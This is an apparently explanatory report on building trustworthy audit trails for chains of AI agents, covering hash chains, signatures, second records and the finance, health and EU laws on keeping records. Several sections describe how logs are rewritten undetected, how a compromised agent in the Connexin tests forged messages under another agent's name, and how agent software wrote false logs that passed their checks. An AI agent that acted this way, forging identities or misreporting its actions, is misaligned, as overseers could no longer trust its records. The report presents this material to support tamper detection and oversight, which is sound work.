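An audit trail can mislead an investigator if somebody changes an entry after the system wrote it, or if the entry was false from the start. Suppose the supplier's log correctly shows that its agent reported an income of 24,000, and an employee later changes the figure to 52,000 so that the bank appears to have ignored a correct figure. Cryptography is good at exposing this kind of tampering, but it can't help if the entry was already false when it reached the log, for example because one agent sent a message in another agent's name.

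### Hash chains

A hash function turns any text into a short code called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, a tiny change gives a completely different one, and finding two texts with the same hash is impractical. In a hash chain, each entry stores the hash of the entry before it. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces hash chains to Haber and Stornetta, who used them to timestamp documents.

Suppose the supplier's log has three entries. The hashes here are invented and have four characters, while real ones usually have 64:

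| Entry | Content | Stored hash of the previous entry | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Annual income: 24,000 | None | 7c1e |
| 2 | Result sent to the bank | 7c1e | 3fa8 |
| 3 | Task closed | 3fa8 | d06b |

An auditor checks the chain by recomputing each hash and comparing it with the one stored in the next entry. If the employee changes 24,000 to 52,000, the hash of entry 1 becomes b940. Entry 2 still stores 7c1e, so the chain is broken.

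A careful employee would repair it:

1. Put b940 into entry 2, which changes that entry's own hash to e215.
2. Put e215 into entry 3, which changes that entry's own hash to 48f7.

Every link now matches again. The only sign of the change is that the last hash, called the head, is no longer d06b. An auditor can notice this only if someone outside the supplier kept a copy of the old head. In *aiAuthZ*, Kodathala (2026) acknowledges that someone with full access to the database could rewrite an entire log of the same kind undetected unless an outsider holds the head.

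Changing the final entry is even easier, because no later entry stores its hash. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) edited entries at ten places in a log of 10,000 events. Checking the hash chain alone detected nine of the edits but missed the one to the final event. It also missed every fork, where an operator keeps two versions of the log and shows them to different people. Comparing the logs with codes published outside the system detected all the forks.

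The supplier could send its head every hour to the bank, or to a timestamping service that neither firm controls. *Mandato* (2026) notes that in the EU, a timestamp from a provider with qualified status also carries a legal presumption of integrity. An employee can rewrite the latest entries unnoticed until the head leaves the supplier, so sending it only once a day leaves up to a day's entries exposed.

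Bindschaedler and colleagues publish their codes on a blockchain, a shared database that no single party controls. They put the cost per 100,000 events at $2.30 on a cheap network and $6,885 on Ethereum's main network. They recommend a blockchain for firms that haven't agreed on a neutral party, but accept that a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler for firms that have. A bank and its supplier can name a timestamping service in their existing contract, so they have little reason to use a blockchain.

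### Merkle trees and signatures

To check entry 1 against the head of a chain, an auditor has to work through every later entry. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the entries in pairs. Suppose the supplier's log has a fourth entry, about another applicant:

```
h1, h2, h3, h4 = the hashes of entries 1 to 4
h12  = H(h1, h2)
h34  = H(h3, h4)
root = H(h12, h34)
```

An outsider holds the root, as it would hold the head of a chain. To prove that entry 1 is in the log, the supplier gives the auditor entry 1, h2 and h34. The auditor computes h1, then h12, then the root, and compares the result with the outsider's copy. The auditor never sees the other applicant's entry. The proof needs only 20 hashes in a log of a million entries. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, uses this method for billions of certificates, according to *Right to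 History* (2026).

A digital signature shows who vouched for a log. If the supplier signs the head d06b with its secret key, it can't later claim that the bank made up d06b. The signature doesn't prevent a rewrite, because the supplier still has the key and can sign 48f7 too. But the bank would then have two signed heads for the same three entries, which is strong evidence that the supplier changed its log.

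Signatures can also become less secure with age. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack, found using the company's AI, that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The attack affects no systems in use. But a bank may need its logs for years, so it should be ready to timestamp old log heads again with a newer method before the old one fails.

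### Integrity levels and their cost

Nian and colleagues grade the integrity of a log on four levels. None of the levels requires an outsider to hold the head, so even the highest leaves a gap:

| Level | Protection | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0: none | None | Anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed |
| 1: append-only | The system prevents deletion and reordering | No cryptographic link between entries |
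| 2: hash-chained | Changing an entry breaks the links after it | Someone can recompute the whole chain |
| 3: signed | Outsiders can verify entries without relying on the original system | Whoever holds the key can sign a new version |

A supplier that signs its own log therefore reaches level 3 but can still rewrite the log. A bank should ask for both signed logs and regular copies of the log's head.

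Delay and storage are poor reasons to accept a weaker audit trail. The checking tool that Nian and colleagues tested also links its signed records in a hash chain. Its median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of 1,000 consecutive checks took no more than 23.1 milliseconds, while a language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. Most of the measured steps belong to the check itself, such as sending the action to the checker and applying the policy, so logging alone should take less time. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event for their log, or roughly 5 gigabytes a day for ten million actions. Both groups tested their own software, and the second used mostly synthetic work, but users would hardly notice the delays even if they were ten times longer.

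### Forged messages in a clinical pipeline

None of these methods can show whether an entry was true when the system wrote it. Alzahrani and Alaskar (2026), in *Can the Audit Trail Be Trusted?*, investigated this problem by testing Connexin, a clinical research system they had built. In such a system, one agent might define a group of patients, another might check drug doses and a third might review the result.

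Connexin runs each agent in an isolated environment on its own network. Agents can communicate only through a relay, which checks that each message follows a permitted route and then logs it. The system had passed all its own tests. Alzahrani and Alaskar then assumed that an attacker controlled one agent, the worker, and ran each of twelve attacks 100 times:

| Requirement | What the attacker tried to do | Blocked by the original design | Blocked by the revised design |
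|---|---|---|---|
| Containment | Leave the permitted routes | 500 of 500 | 500 of 500 |
| Attribution | Act under a false, reused or missing identity | 0 of 200 | 300 of 300 |
| Separation | Read or interfere with another agent's messages | 0 of 200 | 200 of 200 |
| Protected oversight | Read the log or reach the internet | 0 of 200 | 200 of 200 |

The attribution totals differ because the original design had no credentials, so the attack that omits them didn't apply.

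The original log contained all 100 messages the worker forged, but listed every one under the name of another agent, the reviewer. It recorded nothing when the worker read messages meant for another agent. An incident review would have blamed the reviewer's model or instructions for the worker's forgeries. Alzahrani and Alaskar say a trusted but wrong log is arguably worse than a missing one, because it makes investigators confident in a wrong conclusion. A hash chain would only have protected the misattributed entries from later changes.

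The main fault in the original design was that the relay took the sender's name from the message itself. In the revised design, each agent has its own credential, which the relay uses to identify the sender. Agents can read only their own messages and can't read the log. When the relay refuses a request, it logs both the identity the agent claimed and the one its credential proves. The relay changes took about 80 lines of code. Compared with sending a small message directly, using the relay added a median delay of 0.53 milliseconds, up from 0.29 milliseconds in the original design. With 16 simultaneous senders, the relay handled 8% fewer messages.

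The 600 successful attacks represent only six weaknesses, because a scripted attack on fixed software usually works every time or never, and the researchers designed the revision to remove those six. They used two agents on one host, with artificial messages and no language model, so the test shows what a compromised agent could do but not how often one would try. They also assumed that the relay itself was secure. Even so, one such weakness can make a log unreliable, and Connexin's ordinary tests had missed all six. Alzahrani and Alaskar suggest that review committees ask whether anyone has tested a system with a compromised agent, and hospitals could ask their suppliers the same question.

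Credentials also prove only who sent a message, so they would not have caught the misread payslip.

### Why a second record helps

The software that runs an agent usually writes the agent's log too. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made one such program write false logs. The program left out the model's reply in 14 runs and added a sentence the model never wrote in another 14. The log's hash chain passed its check all 28 times. The researchers also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the framework.

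Audit logs can lose entries even when no one attacks them. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, left rejected tool calls out of its logs in 19 of 28 runs. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) found that a log silently lost 9.66% of its records when two processes wrote to it at once, and 31.32% when eight did. A hash chain built from the surviving records would look complete, but numbering the actions before they reach the log would reveal the gaps.

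Reading a log carefully is not enough to tell whether it has been altered. In one test by Dai and colleagues, an AI reviewer recognised 49% of altered logs and wrongly suspected 5% of unaltered ones. Human readers, judging by majority vote, recognised 37% and wrongly suspected 10%.

Checking the agent's own log against a second record worked much better. The researchers made this record outside the software that ran the agent, logging the agent's traffic with its model and the processes it started. An event that appeared only in the outside record was an omission, and one that appeared only in the agent's log was an invention or a change. With rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. The test used coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so a loan process that runs for days may be harder to check.

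Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, explains why a signature can't replace the second record. In one example, an agent's signed log passes every check and lists three external emails with attachments, but the mail system shows four. Zhao proves that if an agent could break a rule without changing any independent record, no reliable test of those records can establish that it always followed the rule. Disproving such a claim is easier, since one well-documented breach is enough. Zhao recommends naming a second writer for every type of important action and comparing the two records routinely. The comparison may not show who acted, since the fourth email could have come from a person using the agent's account. This is another reason to give each agent its own account.

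In the loan example, the bank's gateway can keep a second record of the supplier's answer. If it records 24,000 when the answer arrives, the supplier can't convincingly change its own entry to 52,000 later. The supplier's call to the document reader bypasses the gateway, so the company that runs the reader has to keep the second record of that call. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes whoever operates the orchestration layer responsible for keeping audit trails coherent across firms. Here that is the bank, which would need a contractual right to see both companies' records.

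### Patient and customer data in logs

A log that lets a firm explain a refused loan or a wrong dose will usually contain personal data, and keeping a second record may create another copy of that data. Zhao therefore advises keeping only the fields needed to compare the two records. EU data protection law requires firms to limit the personal data they hold, correct mistakes and delete data they no longer need. But deleting an entry from a hash chain breaks the chain. Nian and colleagues acknowledge this conflict but don't resolve it.

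The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, addresses a similar problem in its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026). The board doesn't accept technical impossibility as an excuse for breaking the law. It advises firms to keep personal data off the blockchain and store on it only a proof that the data existed. The guidelines don't fully cover a blockchain that one firm runs for itself, but they suggest that the same safeguards could be useful there.

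Redaction is the simplest compromise. A hospital can replace a patient's name with a case number before writing the log entry, but the entry is still personal data as long as the hospital can link the number to the patient. Removing more detail may destroy the evidence. If the bank had redacted the amount and pay period on the payslip, nobody could use the log to explain the refusal.

A firm can also put only a hash of the document in the log and keep the document elsewhere. An ordinary hash protects short values badly, because someone looking for an applicant's income can hash every whole number up to 200,000 and check for a match, which takes a laptop less than a second. A keyed hash prevents this as long as the key stays secret. The EDPB still counts a keyed hash as personal data, but expects that nobody will be able to link it to the original once the firm deletes the key, provided the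 key never leaked and the method remains secure.

Encryption with separately stored keys preserves more of the evidence. Kodathala's system can erase an entry's encrypted contents but keep its row, so the chain still passes its check. Bindschaedler and colleagues give every event its own key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can read only those three. But the software derives these keys from a batch key, so a firm that deletes one event's key can compute it again. To erase the event, the firm has to destroy or replace the batch key, which affects the other events in the batch. A hospital might do better with a separate key for each patient.

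If the bank corrects a record by overwriting 24,000 with 52,000, it destroys the evidence of the mistake. It should normally add a new entry that corrects the old one. The EDPB accepts this in some cases, but in others the law requires erasure.

Every form of erasure limits later investigations, because investigators can't use a hash to work out how the agent misread a payslip that no longer exists. The bank should therefore keep the key for as long as it may need to investigate, within the legal retention limits, and restrict who can use it. When that period ends, the bank should delete both the key and the encrypted payslip, because someone may eventually break the encryption.

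## Record-keeping duties in finance, health care and EU law

How long a firm must keep a record depends on the type of firm and record. A US broker must keep business messages for three years, while an EU hospital may soon have to keep an AI system's logs for at least six months. Most of the rules are older than AI agents. They usually require firms to record a person's name or a document's history, and few require a record of how one agent passed work to another.

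### Brokers' records under SEC Rule 17a-4

Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) lists the records that brokers must preserve. The July 2026 text, in eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, includes several kinds that agents may affect:

| Record | Minimum period | How an agent might be involved |
|---|---|---|
| Ledgers and daily records of trades | Six years | An agent enters a trade |
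| Business communications, and any approvals of them | Three years | An agent answers a customer |
| Powers of attorney and other evidence of discretionary authority over an account | Three years | A customer lets the broker's agent trade without asking first |
| Documentation of unauthorised access to customer information | Three years | An agent opens files it had no permission to open |
| Reports produced to look for unusual activity in customer accounts | 18 months | A surveillance agent writes the report |

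The duty to keep evidence of discretionary authority comes closest to requiring a delegation record. But it covers only the first delegation, from the customer to the broker. If the broker's portfolio agent authorizes a trading agent to sell up to 500 shares, the rule does not specifically require a record of that authorization.

Under the entry on unusual activity, a broker doesn't have to store these reports if it can produce them on request. If it has changed its software in the meantime, it must also explain each change that affected the report. A similar duty would suit AI agents in general, since a model update can make an old result impossible to repeat.

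Brokers once had to keep electronic records in a format that nobody could rewrite or erase. *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers*, an SEC guide to changes the agency adopted in 2022, explains that they may now use a system with an audit trail instead. The trail must show every change and deletion, when it happened and, "if applicable", which individual made it. It must also let someone re-create the original record.

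This kind of audit trail is much narrower than an investigator of agents needs, because it covers what happened to a stored record and not how the broker reached a decision. Suppose a sub-agent reports a "high" tolerance for risk when the customer's form says "low", and another agent buys the customer risky options. If an employee later changes "high" to "low", the trail must preserve the original word and the time of the change, but it doesn't have to show which form the sub-agent read.

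It would be risky for a broker to argue that an agent is not an "individual" and that the trail therefore need not identify the agent that created a record, because the rule also requires any other information needed to ensure that the record is authentic and reliable.

The rule is stricter with suppliers than most contracts are. A company that keeps a broker's required records must normally give the SEC a signed undertaking that the records belong to the broker and that it will hand them over promptly. A cloud company can sign a less demanding undertaking if the broker can access the records without its help. A similar right would help the refused borrower's bank, but the rule covers only records the broker has to keep, and a supplier's own log of how its agent read a form may not be one of them.

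### Are messages between agents business records?

Neither the SEC nor FINRA has decided whether a prompt to an AI model, or the model's answer, is a record under Rule 17a-4. Saurack (2026), in *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance*, traces the disagreement to whether people compare a prompt to an internet search, which brokers have never had to keep, or to a message to a colleague, which they must keep for three years.

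Diamond and Sheridan, in *AI Prompts and Responses*, imagine a compliance officer who has ChatGPT draft a supervisory procedure and keeps none of the exchange. The procedure turns out to lack key elements, and FINRA wants to know who wrote it. They give three arguments that the officer had no duty to keep the prompts:

- communication takes place between people, and a prompt is a command to a computer
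- the rule covers only messages about the broker's "business as such", which arguably means trading securities and not compliance
- the rule mentions internal memos specifically, which suggests that it leaves out other one-sided messages

The argument about "business as such" has been somewhat weaker since February 2026, when a federal court in Illinois rejected a similar argument from Arete Wealth Management. The firm had claimed that the phrase was unconstitutionally vague and that some of its staff's texts fell outside it.

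On the other side, Diamond and Sheridan argue that a prompt to a public chatbot reaches a company whose staff may review it, that the exchange looks like a conversation, and that it could show a regulator how carefully the officer worked. The first argument doesn't apply if the broker runs the model on its own servers. The third is better, because if these exchanges weren't kept, a broker could hide how it made a decision by having software make it.

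Messages that reach customers are easier to classify. FINRA holds brokers responsible for their communications whether a person or an AI writes them. Plyler (2025) notes in *FINRA Highlights Trends and Risks in Member Firms' Use of GenAI* that a chatbot's output may count as correspondence, a retail communication or an institutional communication, depending on who receives it, and that each type needs suitable review and retention.

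The discussion so far concerns people who type to a model. When a broker's agent sends a request to a supplier's agent, the message leaves the firm. The broker would have to keep the same message if an employee had emailed it, and it would be hard to justify treating the agent's message differently. Messages between two agents inside the broker are harder to classify. They resemble internal memos, but they also resemble one program calling another, which firms have not treated as a communication. A broker should at least keep the internal messages that carry an instruction or a fact affecting a customer.

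FINRA's December 2025 report says monitoring "may include" storing prompt and output logs and tracking which model version a firm used and when, which is softer advice than some summaries suggest. FINRA published the next edition on 7 December 2026. Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, reports that it suggests detailed activity logs for agents and warns of the agents' "limited auditability". A quarter of FINRA's member firms now report using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. According to Saurack, lawyers are already telling brokers to treat prompt and output logs as business records.

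The SEC may soon narrow firms' duty to keep business messages. Sidley's *What to Expect in SEC Rulemaking* explains that the rule has used the phrase "business as such" since 1961 without defining it. From 2022, the SEC and FINRA imposed more than $1.1 billion in penalties on firms that had failed to keep business messages, many of them sent through unapproved apps. The SEC now plans to loosen the rule, and ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) reports that the agency's agenda scheduled the proposal for October.

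Diamond and Sheridan doubt that the current SEC would seek large fines over missing prompts. But a message that a broker's agent sends this month may have to stay on file until December 2029. By then a new administration may take a stricter view, and storing the message costs little compared with a large fine.

### Supervision, and what happened at Knight Capital

FINRA's Rule 3110 requires a broker to supervise its business, including any work it gives to software. If a broker uses generative AI for that supervision, FINRA suggests that the broker's procedures address the model's integrity, reliability and accuracy. The rule also requires the broker to assign each registered person to a supervisor. AI agents don't register, so this duty doesn't apply to them directly.

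Some firms have copied the arrangement anyway. Saurack reports that the bank BNY has 134 "digital employees", each with its own login and a human manager responsible for its training and quality control. If the bank's logs link each login to its manager, an investigator can find both the agent and someone to question about it.

In 2012, unsupervised software quickly ruined Knight Capital, a large US broker. Knight had written new code for the system that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A technician copied the code to only seven of the system's eight servers. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on an old trading function, which was still installed on the eighth server. The old function could no longer detect when it had filled an order, so it kept trading.

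On the morning of 1 August, 212 customer orders reached that server. In about 45 minutes it made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which then started doing the same thing. The firm lost more than $460 million.

Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that named the old function. These were a warning, but nobody had set them up as alerts or acted on them, so a better archive would have made no difference that morning.

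In October 2013 the SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the market access rule. The rule requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to have controls that block orders that exceed preset credit limits or look like errors, and to keep a written description of those controls. In its order, the SEC criticised Knight for lacking adequate limits and for having no written procedure for a second technician to check the installation. The SEC enforced the rule because a broker that can send thousands of faulty orders a second endangers the market as well as itself, not because of customer losses.

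### Algorithm identifiers in EU trading reports

EU investment firms must report their trades to a supervisor by the end of the next working day. Since 2018, each report has had to identify the person or algorithm that made the investment decision and the person or algorithm responsible for executing it. This requirement already works at scale and is the closest existing equivalent to a compulsory identity system for agents.

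The UK kept the rule after leaving the EU. The FCA's *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for the investment decision* places the decision-maker in field 57 of the report when the firm trades for itself or has a client's permission to choose investments. Field 59 covers execution. An algorithm's identifier must be unique to its code or trading strategy, and the firm must use it consistently and never give it to another algorithm.

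The purpose is to catch market abuse. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590* (2016) states that whoever chooses the exchange or sets other conditions for an order may be responsible for abuse. With a stable identifier, a supervisor can collect a year of trades by one algorithm and look for a pattern that no single trade would show. Under *Identification of the relevant parties*, exchanges must also record who or what was behind each order, so the evidence includes orders that never became trades.

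The EU has since extended the model to crypto. Springlex's *Identification of person or computer algorithm within the crypto-asset service provider* (2025) reproduces the rule for investment decisions, and a companion article covers the rule for execution.

Now suppose an investment firm manages a client's portfolio with four agents, and a supplier's agent makes a mistake:

| Step | Place in the trade report |
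|---|---|
| A supplier's news agent reports a company's profit of 40 million as a loss | None |
| The firm's portfolio agent decides to sell the shares | Field 57 |
| The firm's risk agent approves the sale | None |
| The firm's trading agent chooses the exchange and the time | Field 59 |

A supervisor would learn from the report which agent decided to sell, but not where the false loss came from. The report has one field for the decision and one for its execution, so if several algorithms share the work, the firm names the one with primary responsibility. The rules also cover only the firm, not the supplier. If a client's own agent had sent the order, field 57 would be blank, because the firm would have made no investment decision.

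These gaps exist because a supervisor that receives millions of reports a day wants a short code it can search, and can ask the firm for a full account later. Adding a delegation identifier to each report would let the supervisor find the right log entries immediately, which seems better than adding a longer list of agents.

Identifiers are also reliable only if the firm knows what it is running. Knight would have given its order system a single identifier, although one server had different code from the other seven. If an agent uses a language model, a new prompt, tool or model version can change its behaviour while the surrounding code stays the same. A firm should issue a new identifier after any of these changes, even if its lawyers think the trading strategy is the same.

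The reporting rules may become lighter. According to RegAlert's *Final Report on RTS 22 on transaction data reporting and RTS* (2025), the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) decided in June 2025 to leave the rules unchanged until it had reviewed all trade reporting together. That review produced ESMA's *Final Report on the Call for Evidence on a comprehensive approach* (2026). Linklaters' *ESMA's final report proposes annual net cost savings* reports that ESMA wants national supervisors to stop acting on errors in certain fields. Anyone hoping to build agent identification on fields 57 and 59 should check whether those two are affected, since firms are unlikely to maintain an identifier carefully if nobody enforces it.

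### Records of a refused loan

In the United States, the main record-keeping rule for the refused loan is Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Rule 17a-4 doesn't apply because the lender is acting as a bank, not a broker. Under Regulation B, the bank must keep a consumer's application, and any written or recorded information it used to evaluate it, for 25 months after notifying the consumer of its decision. It must also keep the notice it sent, whose contents are subject to separate rules.

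In the example, the figure of 24,000 is information the bank used, and the payslip probably is too, so both should still be on file if the applicant complains a year later. But the supplier's log of how its agent read the payslip is not clearly information the bank used. The duty also falls on the bank, so the supplier can delete the log unless their contract forbids it.

### Hospitals under HIPAA

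The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) is the main US law on the privacy of patients' records. Its Security Rule requires hospitals to have ways to "record and examine activity" in systems that hold electronic patient data, but it doesn't list the fields a log must have. The US health department proposed a more detailed version of the rule in January 2025, so a hospital should check the wording in force before designing a log.

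The Security Rule also requires a unique name or number for each user. It defines a user as a person or entity with authorised access, which doesn't clearly include software. But if an agent works under a nurse's login, the hospital can't tell the agent's actions from the nurse's, so it can hardly examine activity in its systems properly.

The HIPAA Security Rule requires hospitals to keep their policies for six years, along with records of any action, activity or assessment that the rule requires them to document. It doesn't expressly mention raw access logs, although people often claim that HIPAA requires hospitals to keep those for six years too. Many hospitals do so anyway, partly because patients can request a list of certain disclosures of their data from the past six years. State law, not HIPAA, usually determines how long a hospital must keep the medical record itself.

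HIPAA covers data passed through a chain of companies better than the finance rules do. A hospital needs a contract with any supplier that handles patient data for it, and that supplier needs one with its own subcontractors. Each of them must protect the data and have audit controls on its own systems. HIPAA doesn't require them to link their log entries to one another's, and the hospital has no automatic right to see a subcontractor's logs.

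HIPAA's bigger limitation is that it protects privacy, not the accuracy of decisions. Suppose a hospital's discharge agent sends a child's weight to a supplier's dosing agent, which reads 66 pounds as 66 kilograms and recommends more than twice the right dose. An access log could show that both agents had permission to open the chart, and when they opened it, without recording the weight or the unit. The hospital would satisfy the audit-control rule but couldn't use its log to explain the dose.

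Hospital guidance doesn't yet fill this gap. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published voluntary guidance that covers governance, monitoring and confidential reporting of safety problems. It is sensible advice for buying and running AI tools in general but doesn't set out what agents should log when they delegate to each other. On that question, the Connexin tests, in which a compromised agent forged another's messages, are of more practical help to hospitals.

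### Electronic records for the FDA

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has stricter rules on electronic records, known as 21 CFR Part 11. They apply to records that FDA rules require, such as those from drug trials and drug factories, so they do not cover most ordinary patient charts. A hospital that tests a new drug may have to follow Part 11 for its trial records but not for its other patients' charts.

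Part 11 requires a secure, computer-generated audit trail with the date and time of every entry or action that creates, changes or deletes a record. A correction must not hide the earlier value, so if an agent enters a blood pressure of 210 and a nurse corrects it to 120, both figures must remain visible. The trial centre must keep the trail for at least as long as the record. For a drug the FDA approves, that normally means until two years after approval, which can be many years after the agent made the entry. In 2003 guidance that narrowed how it applies Part 11, the FDA said it would use discretion in enforcing the audit-trail requirement, though its other rules on trial records still apply.

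The rules are worded for human users. The trail covers "operator entries and actions", which leaves unclear whether an agent is an operator or a tool of the person who started it. The requirements for electronic signatures are clearer. Each signature must belong to a single individual, so an agent can't sign. Where the rules require a signature, a doctor has to approve the agent's work, so the chain ends with a responsible person. But if an agent prepares 300 entries and the doctor signs them all at once, the file shows that they were approved, but not that anyone read them.

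### Automatic logs under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is the only law discussed here that requires logs specifically because a system uses AI. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and major changes to the system, and monitor how it performs in use.

The Act lists the specific fields a log must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the data that led to a match and the people who checked the result. For other systems, such as a credit agent, the provider has to decide which events matter.

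Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers, unless other laws, particularly data protection law, provide otherwise. Banks and other financial institutions subject to EU internal governance rules keep the logs with the documentation they hold under financial services law. Six months would be enough for an applicant who complains in March about a refusal in December, but not for one who learns of the mistake a year later.

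Both articles apply only to logs under the firm's control, which leaves a serious gap in a delegation chain. The supplier of the agent that reads payslips is probably neither a provider nor a deployer under the high-risk rules, and the bank doesn't control the supplier's log. These articles may therefore not require anyone to keep the only entry that shows the misreading. The Act requires the bank to have a written agreement with the supplier, and the bank can use it to close the gap if it covers logs and how long the supplier keeps them.

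What the logs contain also depends on what the bank treats as the high-risk system. If it counts all four agents as one system, its logs should include the exchange in which the income figure arrived. If it counts only the credit agent, the log may begin with a "verified" income of 24,000. The Act doesn't draw this boundary for agent networks. A bank that draws it narrowly will have less to log, which will leave it with much less evidence to show an investigator.

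Many agents in regulated firms fall outside these duties. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not motor insurance, so the agents that handled the dented door claim need no logs under Article 12. Trading agents aren't on the list either, and the entry on credit scoring excludes systems that detect financial fraud.

A draft technical standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, may supply some of the missing detail. It describes what logging functions an AI system should have and how to structure the information. European standards bodies have been working on a version to support the Act. If the European Commission accepts that version and publishes its reference in the Official Journal, providers that follow it will be presumed to meet the requirements it covers. The draft concerns events in an AI system, so a firm would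 probably still need to add its own delegation identifiers.

### The new timetable

Delays to standards like this one were a main reason for postponing the Act's high-risk duties. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved most of them to two later dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses on the Act's list, such as credit scoring and sorting emergency patients | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
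| AI in products under EU safety laws, such as many medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

A hospital could therefore face both dates, one for an agent that sorts emergency patients and another for the AI in a scanner. Systems in use before the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. Agents may lose that exemption quickly because suppliers change them often, though a firm could reasonably argue that a minor model update is not a significant design change. Firms would be wise to start logging now, because logging is difficult to add to an agent that several companies already depend on.

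### How the rules compare

In this table, "fit" means how far each rule would help an outsider to reconstruct work that passed between agents:

| Rule | Trigger | Required content | Retention | Fit with a delegation chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | A broker makes or receives a listed record | Trades, business communications, evidence of discretionary authority | Mostly three or six years | Partial: strong on storage, unclear on messages between agents |
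| FINRA Rule 3110 | A broker carries on its business | Written supervisory procedures | Three years after the broker stops using them | Weak: logs of prompts and outputs are only a suggestion |
| EU trade reports | An investment firm makes a reportable trade | The person or algorithm behind the decision and the execution | Five years | Partial: identifies agents, but only one for each role and only inside the firm |
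| Regulation B | A US lender decides on an application | The application, the information used and the notice | 25 months for consumers | Partial: keeps the wrong figure but perhaps not its cause |
| HIPAA Security Rule | A system holds electronic patient data | Activity in the system, with no list of fields | Six years for required documentation, with no express period for raw logs | Partial: reaches subcontractors but needn't record the data behind a decision |
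| FDA Part 11 | A firm keeps an FDA-required record electronically | Every entry, change and deletion, with its time | At least as long as the record | Partial: good on changes, silent on delegation |
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | A system is high-risk, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Events relevant to risk and monitoring | At least six months, with special rules for financial institutions | Potentially good inside one system, weak where a supplier controls the log |

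## Duties to explain, audit and disclose automated decisions

The bank could keep a perfect audit trail of the refused loan and never show it to the applicant. Other laws determine what the applicant may learn, including the reasons a firm must give, the right to have a person review the decision, and the tests a firm must publish. Lawmakers wrote most of these laws for one firm using one piece of software, so some apply to chains of agents better than others.

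### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Under Regulation B, a US lender must normally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must give its main reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them. The reasons must be specific and, under the official commentary, must describe the factors the lender actually considered. Neither the regulation nor the commentary makes an exception for AI. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that a lender can't excuse a vague notice by pointing to the complexity of its model.

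The bank's letter agent could explain the refusal in several ways:

| Reason in the letter | Does it satisfy Regulation B? | Would the applicant spot the mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| "You did not reach our qualifying score" | No | No |
| "Your debts are too high" | No, because the credit agent didn't refuse the loan for that reason | No |
| "Your income is too low for this loan" | Probably | Perhaps |
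| "Your payslip shows 24,000 a year and we require 35,000" | Yes | Almost certainly |

The third letter probably complies even though it is wrong about the applicant, because low income is the factor the credit agent considered. The commentary doesn't require a lender to explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant, so the bank can leave out the figure that would expose the error.

Three agents contributed to this letter. The supplier's agent produced the income figure, the credit agent applied the policy and the letter agent chose the words. Under the commentary, a lender that combines a scoring system with human judgement must take its reasons from the component the applicant failed. By analogy, this applicant failed at the credit agent, so the bank doesn't have to mention the earlier step where the mistake happened.

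If the letter agent receives only the word "refused" and the applicant's file, it can easily write a plausible reason that played no part in the decision, such as the applicant's debts. The credit agent should therefore send its reason with the refusal, so that the letter agent only has to word it. Regulation B excuses inadvertent mechanical, electronic or clerical errors in a notice only if the lender shows that it had reasonable procedures to prevent them.

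The Fair Credit Reporting Act may help the applicant more. When a lender bases a refusal on a report from a consumer reporting agency, such as a credit bureau, it must name the agency. The applicant can then get a free copy of the report and dispute errors, which the agency usually has 30 days to investigate. The supplier may or may not count as such an agency. It evaluates information about consumers for a fee, but it could argue that it only processes a document the bank already has. If it doesn't count, the applicant can still ask the bank in writing, within 60 days, what kind of outside information the bank relied on.

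### When a score is itself the decision

In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The regulation's example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A firm may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly agreed, or if a law authorises it. In the first two cases, the person has the right to have a human step in, to give their own view and to contest the decision.

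In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice extended this right to companies that don't deal with the applicant directly. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, gave it a poor score for her. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, it described its method in general terms, kept the details secret and argued that only the lender had made a decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, people might get no explanation, since the lender can't explain a score it didn't calculate and the bureau could refuse to.

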